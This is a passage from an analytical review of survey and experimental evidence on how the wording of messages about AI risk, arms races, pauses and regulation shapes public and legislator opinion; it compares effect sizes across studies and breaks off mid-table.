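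The existential-risk headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with p-values in brackets, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

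| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the only result that supports the critics. Its p-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and Study 3, which had more participants and used the same scale, found a slight rise instead. If the two studies were about equally precise, their average is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible. The one clearly significant result is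 in the opposite direction, since the headlines about catastrophe in Study 1 also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. But a person can rate both these risks and catastrophic ones highly, while a committee has to divide its time between, for example, bioweapons and hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they report no estimates for the rankings in the main article.

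The article gives no results for the policy outcomes either, so its published results are about beliefs. The researchers asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one, and in Study 2 they asked about support for AI governance. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present problems. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than it supports the article's title.

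### Messages about progress, energy and jobs

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used some of the shortest messages. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans, all of whom read a definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" frame, which said that, according to some people, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another group read a "Pandora's box" frame, which mentioned many dangers and said that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both frames, and a control group read neither.

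Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more support:

| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both frames | 2.55 |
| Neither frame | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the 0.18-point gap between the two opposed frames was statistically significant. A sentence about the end of humanity made no detectable difference compared with no frame. The combined score also can't show whether the frames affected support for a ban more than support for research funding.

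Some participants also saw pictures, such as the logo of Apple's assistant Siri or a robot from the Terminator films. The pictures had no detectable effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen a frame that matched them. Support averaged 2.70 among people who saw the social progress frame with pictures of familiar assistants and 2.22 among those who saw the Pandora's box frame with pictures of film villains. These are the highest and lowest averages of 16 combinations, so the gap probably exaggerates the true effect.

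Longer messages with specific facts changed beliefs much more. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a paragraph about AI and the environment or no message. The positive paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with other policies. The negative one said that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Each paragraph attributed its facts to either a scientist or a news article, and the choice of source made almost no difference.

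Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. These are the average differences from the control group:

| Question | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Opinions on regulation changed only about a fifth as much as beliefs did, and the evidence for even that change is fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The effect was statistically significant for the negative message (p = 0.027) but not for the positive one (p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract says that positive messages lowered support for regulation.

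The positive message had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, probably because it described almost exactly the technology that the subsidies would pay for. Reading that AI saves energy in buildings gives people a reason to subsidise it there, but it has little bearing on whether AI companies need stricter rules.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the experiments that report effects on policy views. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers, the optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one combined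 the two. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read a political speech.

In the control group, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements slightly increased support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education, even though the optimistic one argued for promoting AI. Perhaps reading any political statement about AI made people think some action was needed.

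Battiston and colleagues also offered participants three real petitions on Change.org, whose texts matched the three statements. The optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign any of them by about 3 points, and the balanced statement lowered it by about 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but around 3 percent did.

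That result is discouraging for campaigners who hope that a change of message will bring people into politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and favours a focus on more concrete harms. Job losses are among the most concrete harms from AI, yet a message about them did not change willingness to sign in this experiment. However, the message was a single statement from an invented politician, which is weak evidence of what a campaign could do.

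### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also included an arms race experiment, which they describe in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article as well, while a control group did not:

- The nationalist article said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
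- The risk article said that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of worsening the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

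The nationalist and common humanity articles had no detectable effect on support for either policy. The risk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent but did not detectably increase support for cooperation. Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies, and 29 percent of those who supported cooperation also supported more military investment.

Only one of the two articles about war had an effect, which is odd. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the appeal to humanity may have weakened the warning. But three articles and two policies gave six chances to find an effect, so the 27 percent could also be partly luck.

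The nationalist article may have failed because all the participants had already read about an arms race, which also means the experiment can't show how race language affects people who haven't heard it. Testing that would require a control group that read about American and Chinese AI with no mention of a race. People who haven't heard race language would also be harder to find today, after years of its use by officials and companies. In a June 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for America to lead the world in AI, so a message about the race might now affect the two parties differently.

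One small pilot suggests that frightening scenarios could make cooperation seem more likely. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group for LessWrong readers estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being a president whose advisers recommended a military strike to stop a Chinese AI. Their estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the other participants', but 38 percent of them also authorised the strike. The sample was small and came from one unusual community, so the pilot only justifies running a larger experiment.

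### A race that people play

If competition itself makes people careless, race language could be an accurate warning about a danger it did not create. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied competition directly by analysing the choices of 338 people who played a game in pairs. Each player ran a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

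A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also paid more in each round. After five rounds, a player who always chose unsafe would lead a player who always chose safe by 7.5 steps to 5. From then on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payments for individual rounds.

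Unsafe choices also created a risk of losing everything earned in the game. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs, and a player's own risk depended on how often they chose unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that people would choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people who were more willing to take risks in a separate task would choose it more often. They detected neither effect.

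The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, in which the clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was the reverse, with slightly more unsafe play when they were ahead.

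The researchers varied only the maximum risk. Whether a player fell behind depended on both players' earlier choices, not on assignment by the researchers. No group developed the technology without a rival, so the game can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. The researchers acknowledge that the links between rounds are associations and don't prove that one round's choice caused the next.

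The game also didn't vary the language. A new version could describe the same choices and payments as a "race" to some pairs and as "parallel projects" to others. If the pairs who read "race" took more risks, the word would be responsible. Without that comparison, the game is evidence about what competitors do, but not about the effect of calling AI development a race.

### How large the effects are

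The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each effect as a share of the full range of answers. It leaves out the arms race experiment because the chapter doesn't make clear what its 27 percent is a percentage of.

| Message | Opinion measured | Change from no message | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI could cause catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 | 6 to 7% |
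| Negative environmental message (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI is good for the environment | −29.4 | 15% |
| Negative environmental message (Brodeur and colleagues) | Stricter environmental rules | +5.4 | 3% |
| Positive environmental message (Brodeur and colleagues) | Subsidies for AI heating and cooling | +15.4 | 8% |
| Pandora's box (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | −0.09 (not significant) | 2% |
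| Pessimistic statement (Battiston and colleagues) | Politicians should intervene | +6.7 points | A yes-or-no question |

The comparison is rough because a yes-or-no question can turn a small change of mind into a changed answer, while a 200-point scale records even tiny changes. Still, the effects on policy opinions are mostly smaller than the effects on beliefs. Support for AI differed by about 5 percent of the scale between opposed messages in Bingaman's experiment, as did support for regulation in Brodeur's. Hou's much longer alarming packet moved its readers by 8 to 10 percent of the scale.

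One reason for the small effects on policy may be that most people already want regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong support for it in all seven countries surveyed in December 2025, including China, India and the United States. A message can't persuade people who already agree, although it could still make them care more about the issue.

Worry about one kind of harm also seems to spread to others. Brodeur's negative message was only about electricity and emissions, but it lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale. Together with the rise in concern about immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, this suggests that alarming messages may make people somewhat more negative about AI as a whole, which is roughly the opposite of what the distraction argument assumes.

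### How long the effects last

Only one of these experiments on AI messages reports whether its effects lasted. About two months after the main survey, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again. The groups that had read different statements no longer differed detectably in their demand for intervention or their support for any specific policy.

A follow-up of that size would very probably have detected the original effects on demand for intervention if they had persisted in full, but it could easily have missed effects half as large. Participants had also heard a great deal of other political news in the meantime, since Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed.

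Research on persuasion in general suggests that most of an effect fades, but some can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. The decline was steeper in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The effect of a conversation with an AI system fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 by the follow-up, and the effect of a human persuader fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

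Both experiments used conversations, which in the British one were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. A single sentence about Pandora's box would presumably have a smaller lasting effect. None of the experiments on AI messages repeated a message over weeks or months, so they can't show whether repetition would offset the fading.

### When people hear both sides

In politics, people who hear one message usually hear its opposite too. Earlier research suggested that opposing frames can cancel each other out. In Bingaman's experiment, people who read both frames scored 2.55, between the scores for each frame alone and close to the control group's 2.50. That fits the earlier research, but each frame alone had such a small effect that there was little to cancel.

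Battiston's balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points. If the good and bad news had counted equally, the rise should have been about 2 points, halfway between the effects of bad news (+6.7) and good news (−2.6). This suggests that the bad news had more influence. But the balanced politician also promised to promote AI and to protect workers, and both promises involve government action, so they may account for the difference.

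The experiment suggests that hearing about AI does not necessarily make people's views more polarized. The pessimistic statement mostly increased worry about jobs among people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic statement mostly reduced it among pessimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose the balanced petition.

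The opposing messages most relevant to AI safety are probably that AI needs stricter rules and that such rules would let China win. In an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Everyone in the poll was given this trade-off, so the poll can't show how much the China argument reduced support for stricter rules. An experiment could measure this by leaving the argument out for a randomly chosen half of the sample. It could also repeat one side's message more often than the other's, as a well-funded campaign would.

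## Polls that ask about the same policy in different words

Most figures on what the public thinks about AI policy come from ordinary polls rather than randomised experiments. Polls that disagree rarely differ only in wording, so it is hard to tell whether the wording caused the disagreement. Agreement is more useful, because if several pollsters describe a policy in different words and get about the same result, the words probably don't matter much.

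### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely American voters recruited in June through online panels. It reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight "framings". The first column below gives each question's place in the published list.

| No. | Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | For the alternative |
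|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Government testing for national security risks | Oppose it | 59% | 23% |
| 12 | Formal safety review before release | Oppose it | 65% | 19% |
| 13 | Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| 14 | More focus on safety review | More focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| 15 | Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| 16 | Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
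| 26 | Regulatory guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| 31 | A bill requiring safety tests | Oppose it | 71% | 13% |

The institute concludes that support persists however the question is framed, but each of the eight wordings describes a different proposal. A voter could want the government to test models for bioweapon risks and still object to a formal review that delays every release.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples, in which different people receive different versions, for several topics. But its *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists every question and notes when only some people received one, marks no split for these eight, so apparently everyone answered all of them. If the list follows the order of the survey, the question with the lowest support came first and the two with the highest came last. Before reaching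 those two, voters would have been asked whether they agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control of these systems".

Question 26, which drew the most support, was also unusually one-sided. The institute says it mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, but this question included no objection to guardrails. It described guardrails as a way to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, and "no regulation" as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users. It mentioned no benefit of having no regulation, such as faster innovation.

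The first two questions come closest to differing only in wording, since both concern government checks on advanced models before release. The first is about national security testing and the second is about a formal safety review. Support for the second was 8 points higher among Democrats and 9 points higher among independents, but only 1 point higher among Republicans. "National security" may appeal more to Republicans, or Democrats may have disliked the first question's description of the federal government, under President Trump, working with major AI companies.

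The AI Policy Institute also favours regulation. Its release about an earlier poll, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), promoted the message that voters "want lawmakers to act". This is a reason to check the institute's results against other polls, though it publishes its full wording, which lets readers see the problems above.

Two universities also found majorities for regulation using their own wording. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59 percent of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In March, Quinnipiac (2026) found that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Majority support for oversight therefore doesn't depend on the institute's wording,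 although 78 percent is probably too high an estimate.

### The same ban against two alternatives

The institute's poll shows the effect of changing the alternative to a policy much more clearly than the effect of changing the policy's wording. The institute asked voters twice about a ban on new data centres in their community, and described the ban identically each time. Voters preferred the ban by 57 percent to 21 when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but preferred the alternative by 47 percent to 38 when the data centres' AI systems would be subject to guardrails.

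Support for allowing data centres thus rose 26 points, with 19 coming from people who had backed the ban and 7 from people who had been unsure. The second question added safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and help for displaced workers, so this is not an equivalence framing. Someone who wants regulated data centres, but would rather have none than unregulated ones, will answer the two questions differently without changing their mind.

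The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which let people say they were neutral, found 49 percent against new data centres in their area, 21 percent in favour and 30 percent neutral. The 49 percent opposed is about halfway between the institute's two figures for the ban.

Support for a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's depended even more on the alternative offered. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66 percent to 21. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 percent chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. At least 29 percent must have preferred guardrails to the ban and the ban to no regulation, which is a consistent set of opinions. A campaigner for the ban could accurately quote the 63 percent, and an opponent the 21 percent.

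Pollsters can also choose how to group the answers. The institute asked whether states should be able to regulate AI. Twenty percent said that states should set their own rules, 50 percent that they should do so until Congress passes a federal law, and 16 percent that they should not regulate AI at all. The institute combined the first two groups and reported that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of federal preemption could combine the last two and report that 66 percent want states to stop, either now or once Congress has acted.

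### "Pause", "ban" and "slow down"

In 2023, the year an open letter called for a six-month pause, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. YouGov asked the question in several versions and found 58 to 61 percent in favour and 19 to 23 percent against. Rethink Priorities thought its somewhat more neutral wording might explain the difference. The answer options may also have contributed, since a fifth of its respondents were neutral. Counting only people who took a side narrows the gap, with support at 67 percent in the Rethink Priorities survey and about 72 to 76 percent in YouGov's.

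Newer polls have found that about two thirds of respondents favour some kind of halt. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey about a pause lasting until stronger regulations were in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, asked about an immediate pause until developers had shown the technology to be safe. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reported that the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

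| Poll | What it asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | A "temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI | 64% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A "ban" on more powerful AI, against no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

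The third row shows that "ban" and "pause" can describe almost the same policy. The AI Policy Institute used the label "Ban", but the policy it described would make more powerful systems illegal only "for the time being", until research proved them safe. The Future of Life Institute attached nearly the same condition to a "pause", and the two figures differ by one point. If voters liked the word "ban" much less than "pause", the AI Policy Institute should have found noticeably lower support. This is rough evidence, because the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between the ban and no regulation, and some may have disliked the word but chosen the ban because they disliked no regulation more.

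The condition for lifting a halt may affect support more than what the halt is called. Verasight, the two institutes and Data for Progress all described a halt that would end once there were rules or evidence of safety, which sounds more reasonable than stopping for its own sake. That could help explain why support was higher than in 2023, but AI also advanced a great deal in between, and none of these surveys repeated the 2023 questions.

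People who say they support a pause may not want development to stop completely. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute also found that 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37 percent supported both slow development and an immediate pause, which are hard to reconcile if taken literally. They may have used both answers to ask for caution. In the same month as the Data for Progress poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Data for Progress asked only whether voters supported or opposed the bill, so support was the closest option for those who wanted a slowdown.

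Questions about speed give steadier results. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71 percent (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In late September, Labow reported 64 percent from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

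The AP-NORC interviews took place less than two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea, yet the result was within a point of Pew's from seven months earlier. The two polls offered different response options. Pew recorded 16 percent as not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers about speed. The extra answers in the AP-NORC poll seem to have gone to "about right" (27 percent against Pew's 19) and "too slow" (8 against 2).

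### Wanting to lead and wanting to be careful

Polls on the AI race can look contradictory. Some find that Americans want their country to lead, and others find that they would accept slower development for the sake of safety.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for America to lead, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important.

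Most of the difference between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent probably comes from which answers each pollster counted, though headlines giving only those two figures would suggest that opinion had collapsed. In RAND's data, 45 percent chose 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43 percent for "extremely" or "very" important. If Pew's "somewhat important" answers are included, its total is 77 percent, close to RAND's 72.

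Neither poll asked what people would give up for the lead. Other pollsters did, and caution won each time:

| Poll | Careful option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
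| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Focus more on safety review | Help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |

The Gallup figures come from Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and the Fox News figures come from Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). A year before its April 2026 poll about losing the lead to China, Change Research also found majority support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

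The size of the majority seems to depend on how demanding the careful option is. Hardly anyone objects to "a careful approach". Gallup's option was also mild because it involved maintaining rules, and many people will prefer keeping a protection to reducing it. "Strict regulation" is more demanding, and it got the lowest support of the four.

People who gave these answers may still want America to lead in AI. In the Gallup poll, 79 percent said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent chose to keep the rules, at least 59 percent must have held both views. The two views are consistent, because people can think a lead is important without putting it above everything else.

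The two concerns can be strongest in the same age group. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 or over thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Older voters were also the most worried in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 73 percent of those aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35.

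RAND went further than its data when it concluded that the public seemed to think winning the race "should be a top national priority", because it asked about leadership without offering other goals for comparison. The AP-NORC poll did include other goals. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten people called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

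Some people may also doubt that the trade-off exists. They might think that safe products sell better abroad, or that a few rules would hardly slow American companies. Their choice of stricter rules would then be weak evidence of how much of the lead they would give up.

### Seven countries and randomly assembled policies

A conjoint experiment is a more systematic way to measure trade-offs. Researchers describe policies as combinations of features, vary the features at random, and ask people to choose between two policies at a time. They can then estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

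In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of seven countries from December 2025, 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
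- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

For example, someone might have to choose between a national safety proposal from a government and an international innovation proposal from technology firms. We can't tell from one choice which feature mattered. But over many thousands of choices, safety and innovation proposals are paired with each of the other features about equally often, so if people consistently favor safety proposals, the purpose must be the reason.

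Across all countries, safety proposals were 12 percentage points more likely to win than innovation proposals, or about 56 percent to 44. This gap understates the preference because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of the pairs, so purpose couldn't affect those choices. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal won roughly 60 percent of the time.

That is still far from the 80 percent to 9 in the Gallup poll, even though Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The innovation option was more attractive in the conjoint because it was regulation that would encourage new technology rather than a reduction in safety rules. People also had to consider two other features, and they read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before choosing. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

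*Governing Artificial Intelligence* randomised the content of the proposals but used only one wording for each feature. Its results are therefore good evidence of which policies people prefer, but they can't show whether "people's safety" persuades them more than, say, "risk management".

### What people think "AI" is

People who answer the same question about regulating AI may also have different technologies in mind. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 Americans first defined AI in their own words. Some described it as computation or a tool that people design, some as an imitation of human intelligence, and some as a sentient, autonomous entity. Someone who thinks of AI as sentient and autonomous might well want a different law from someone who thinks of it as computation.

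The participants rated nine statements, including one that AI can develop a consciousness, then read one of five short definitions and rated the statements again. All the definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, with small variations, such as an added clause that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". The participants' understanding improved, and 21 percent said it had changed. The institute judged two definitions the most effective, one with the clause about consciousness and one without.

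FrameWorks concluded that seeing such a definition is enough to improve understanding. The pilot can't fully support this because everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. One of the nine statements was that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", which the definitions had practically stated.

FrameWorks' larger surveys, with 7,867 people in three waves, included groups that read no text. In the first wave, two of the six texts were bare definitions, and the questions covered policies such as a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. One question described a conditional pause without using the word "pause", asking about halting the use and development of AI by existing companies until an independent assessment was complete and any concerns it raised were addressed. Comparing people who read a definition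 with those who read nothing can show whether the definition changes support for a policy, which the pilot did not measure.

FrameWorks' definition also describes spam filters better than it describes the software agents of 2026. A pollster who used it to introduce a question about frontier models might correct one misunderstanding but create another.

### Which findings survive

Most respondents in these polls support regulation however the question is worded, though the size of the majority varies. Respondents also consistently prefer caution to speed, even when the question mentions China. Support for a temporary halt seems to persist when the halt is called a "ban" instead of a "pause", but it falls by two thirds when the alternative offered is guardrails instead of no regulation. These results suggest that the choice of alternatives in a poll affects the result more than the choice between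 "pause" and "ban".

The preference for government rules over company rules is weaker in some surveys than in the AI Policy Institute's, where it was 62 percent to 24. In the institute's question, companies would write their own standards and judge whether they had met them. In a Gallup poll that allowed more than one answer, 54 percent wanted the government to make rules, 53 percent wanted companies to create a shared set, and only 16 percent wanted each company to make its own. In the conjoint, government proposals had an advantage of only about 3 points over those from technology firms, and the researchers detected no advantage for AI in the workplace.

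Support for international cooperation depends even more on the question asked. The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26 percent opposed it, with Republicans in favour by 49 percent to 33. But when Fox News (2026) asked voters in May to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Republicans chose acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordinating, and independents split evenly. Americans in the conjoint experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules.

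## Evidence from legislators and officials

Public opinion affects AI policy only through the people who write, pass and enforce the rules. There is less evidence about how these people respond to wording than about how the public does, partly because few of them answer researchers' questions. When one team sent a survey on AI to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, only 129 offices took part.

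### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran an experiment through legislators' ordinary email. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to send each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices one of six randomly chosen messages. They registered their plan in advance and published the results in 2023 as *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*.

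The emails varied in content and issue frame. Each contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or just a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each also stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The campaign also invited legislators to a webinar that December (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers measured engagement by whether an office clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

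Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent relative to the plain description, and stories increased it by 34 percent. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff regard the two as equally effective, which surprised them because so many government programmes try to give legislators more technical expertise.

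The comparison with the plain email is weak evidence about framing, since a story about a wrongful arrest gives people more reason to click than an unfamiliar organisation's description of itself. The comparison between the two issue frames is more relevant. In this experiment, legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition, although companies that lobby by warning about China presumably expect that message to get more attention than others.

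The experiment counted how many offices clicked a link or joined a webinar, but did not track how they voted or what else they did about AI afterwards. An aide may also have been the one who clicked. The two frames could have attracted equal numbers of offices and still led them to different policies. An office that read about China might go on to support research funding, while one that read about Williams might try to restrict police use of facial recognition.

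Offices responded to the emails more often in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The second result suggests that an outside group's message gets the most attention before a state has settled on an approach. Most legislators have now heard a great deal about AI, so the same emails might have a smaller effect.

### Whether the public speaks first

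Legislators also hear about AI from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the frames people used on Twitter predicted the frames that members of Congress used there. He collected tweets and New York Times articles about AI from 2017 to 2019 and used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. A text could have more than one frame.

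| Source | Texts about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from the public | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Tweets from members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a single keyword was enough for a text to count, and a long article is more likely than a tweet to contain one.

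Congress's tweets about AI changed much faster than the public's over these three years. The share using an ethics frame rose from almost zero to about half in Congress, and from 5 or 6 percent to about 8 percent among the public. The share of Congress's AI tweets using a competition frame rose from almost zero to about a quarter. Members of Congress evidently did not pick up either frame just by copying the most common tweets.

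Schiff then used two kinds of statistical model. The first asked whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how many extra tweets came from Congress when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, which is a typical distance from the average:

| Subject | Congress's usual tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
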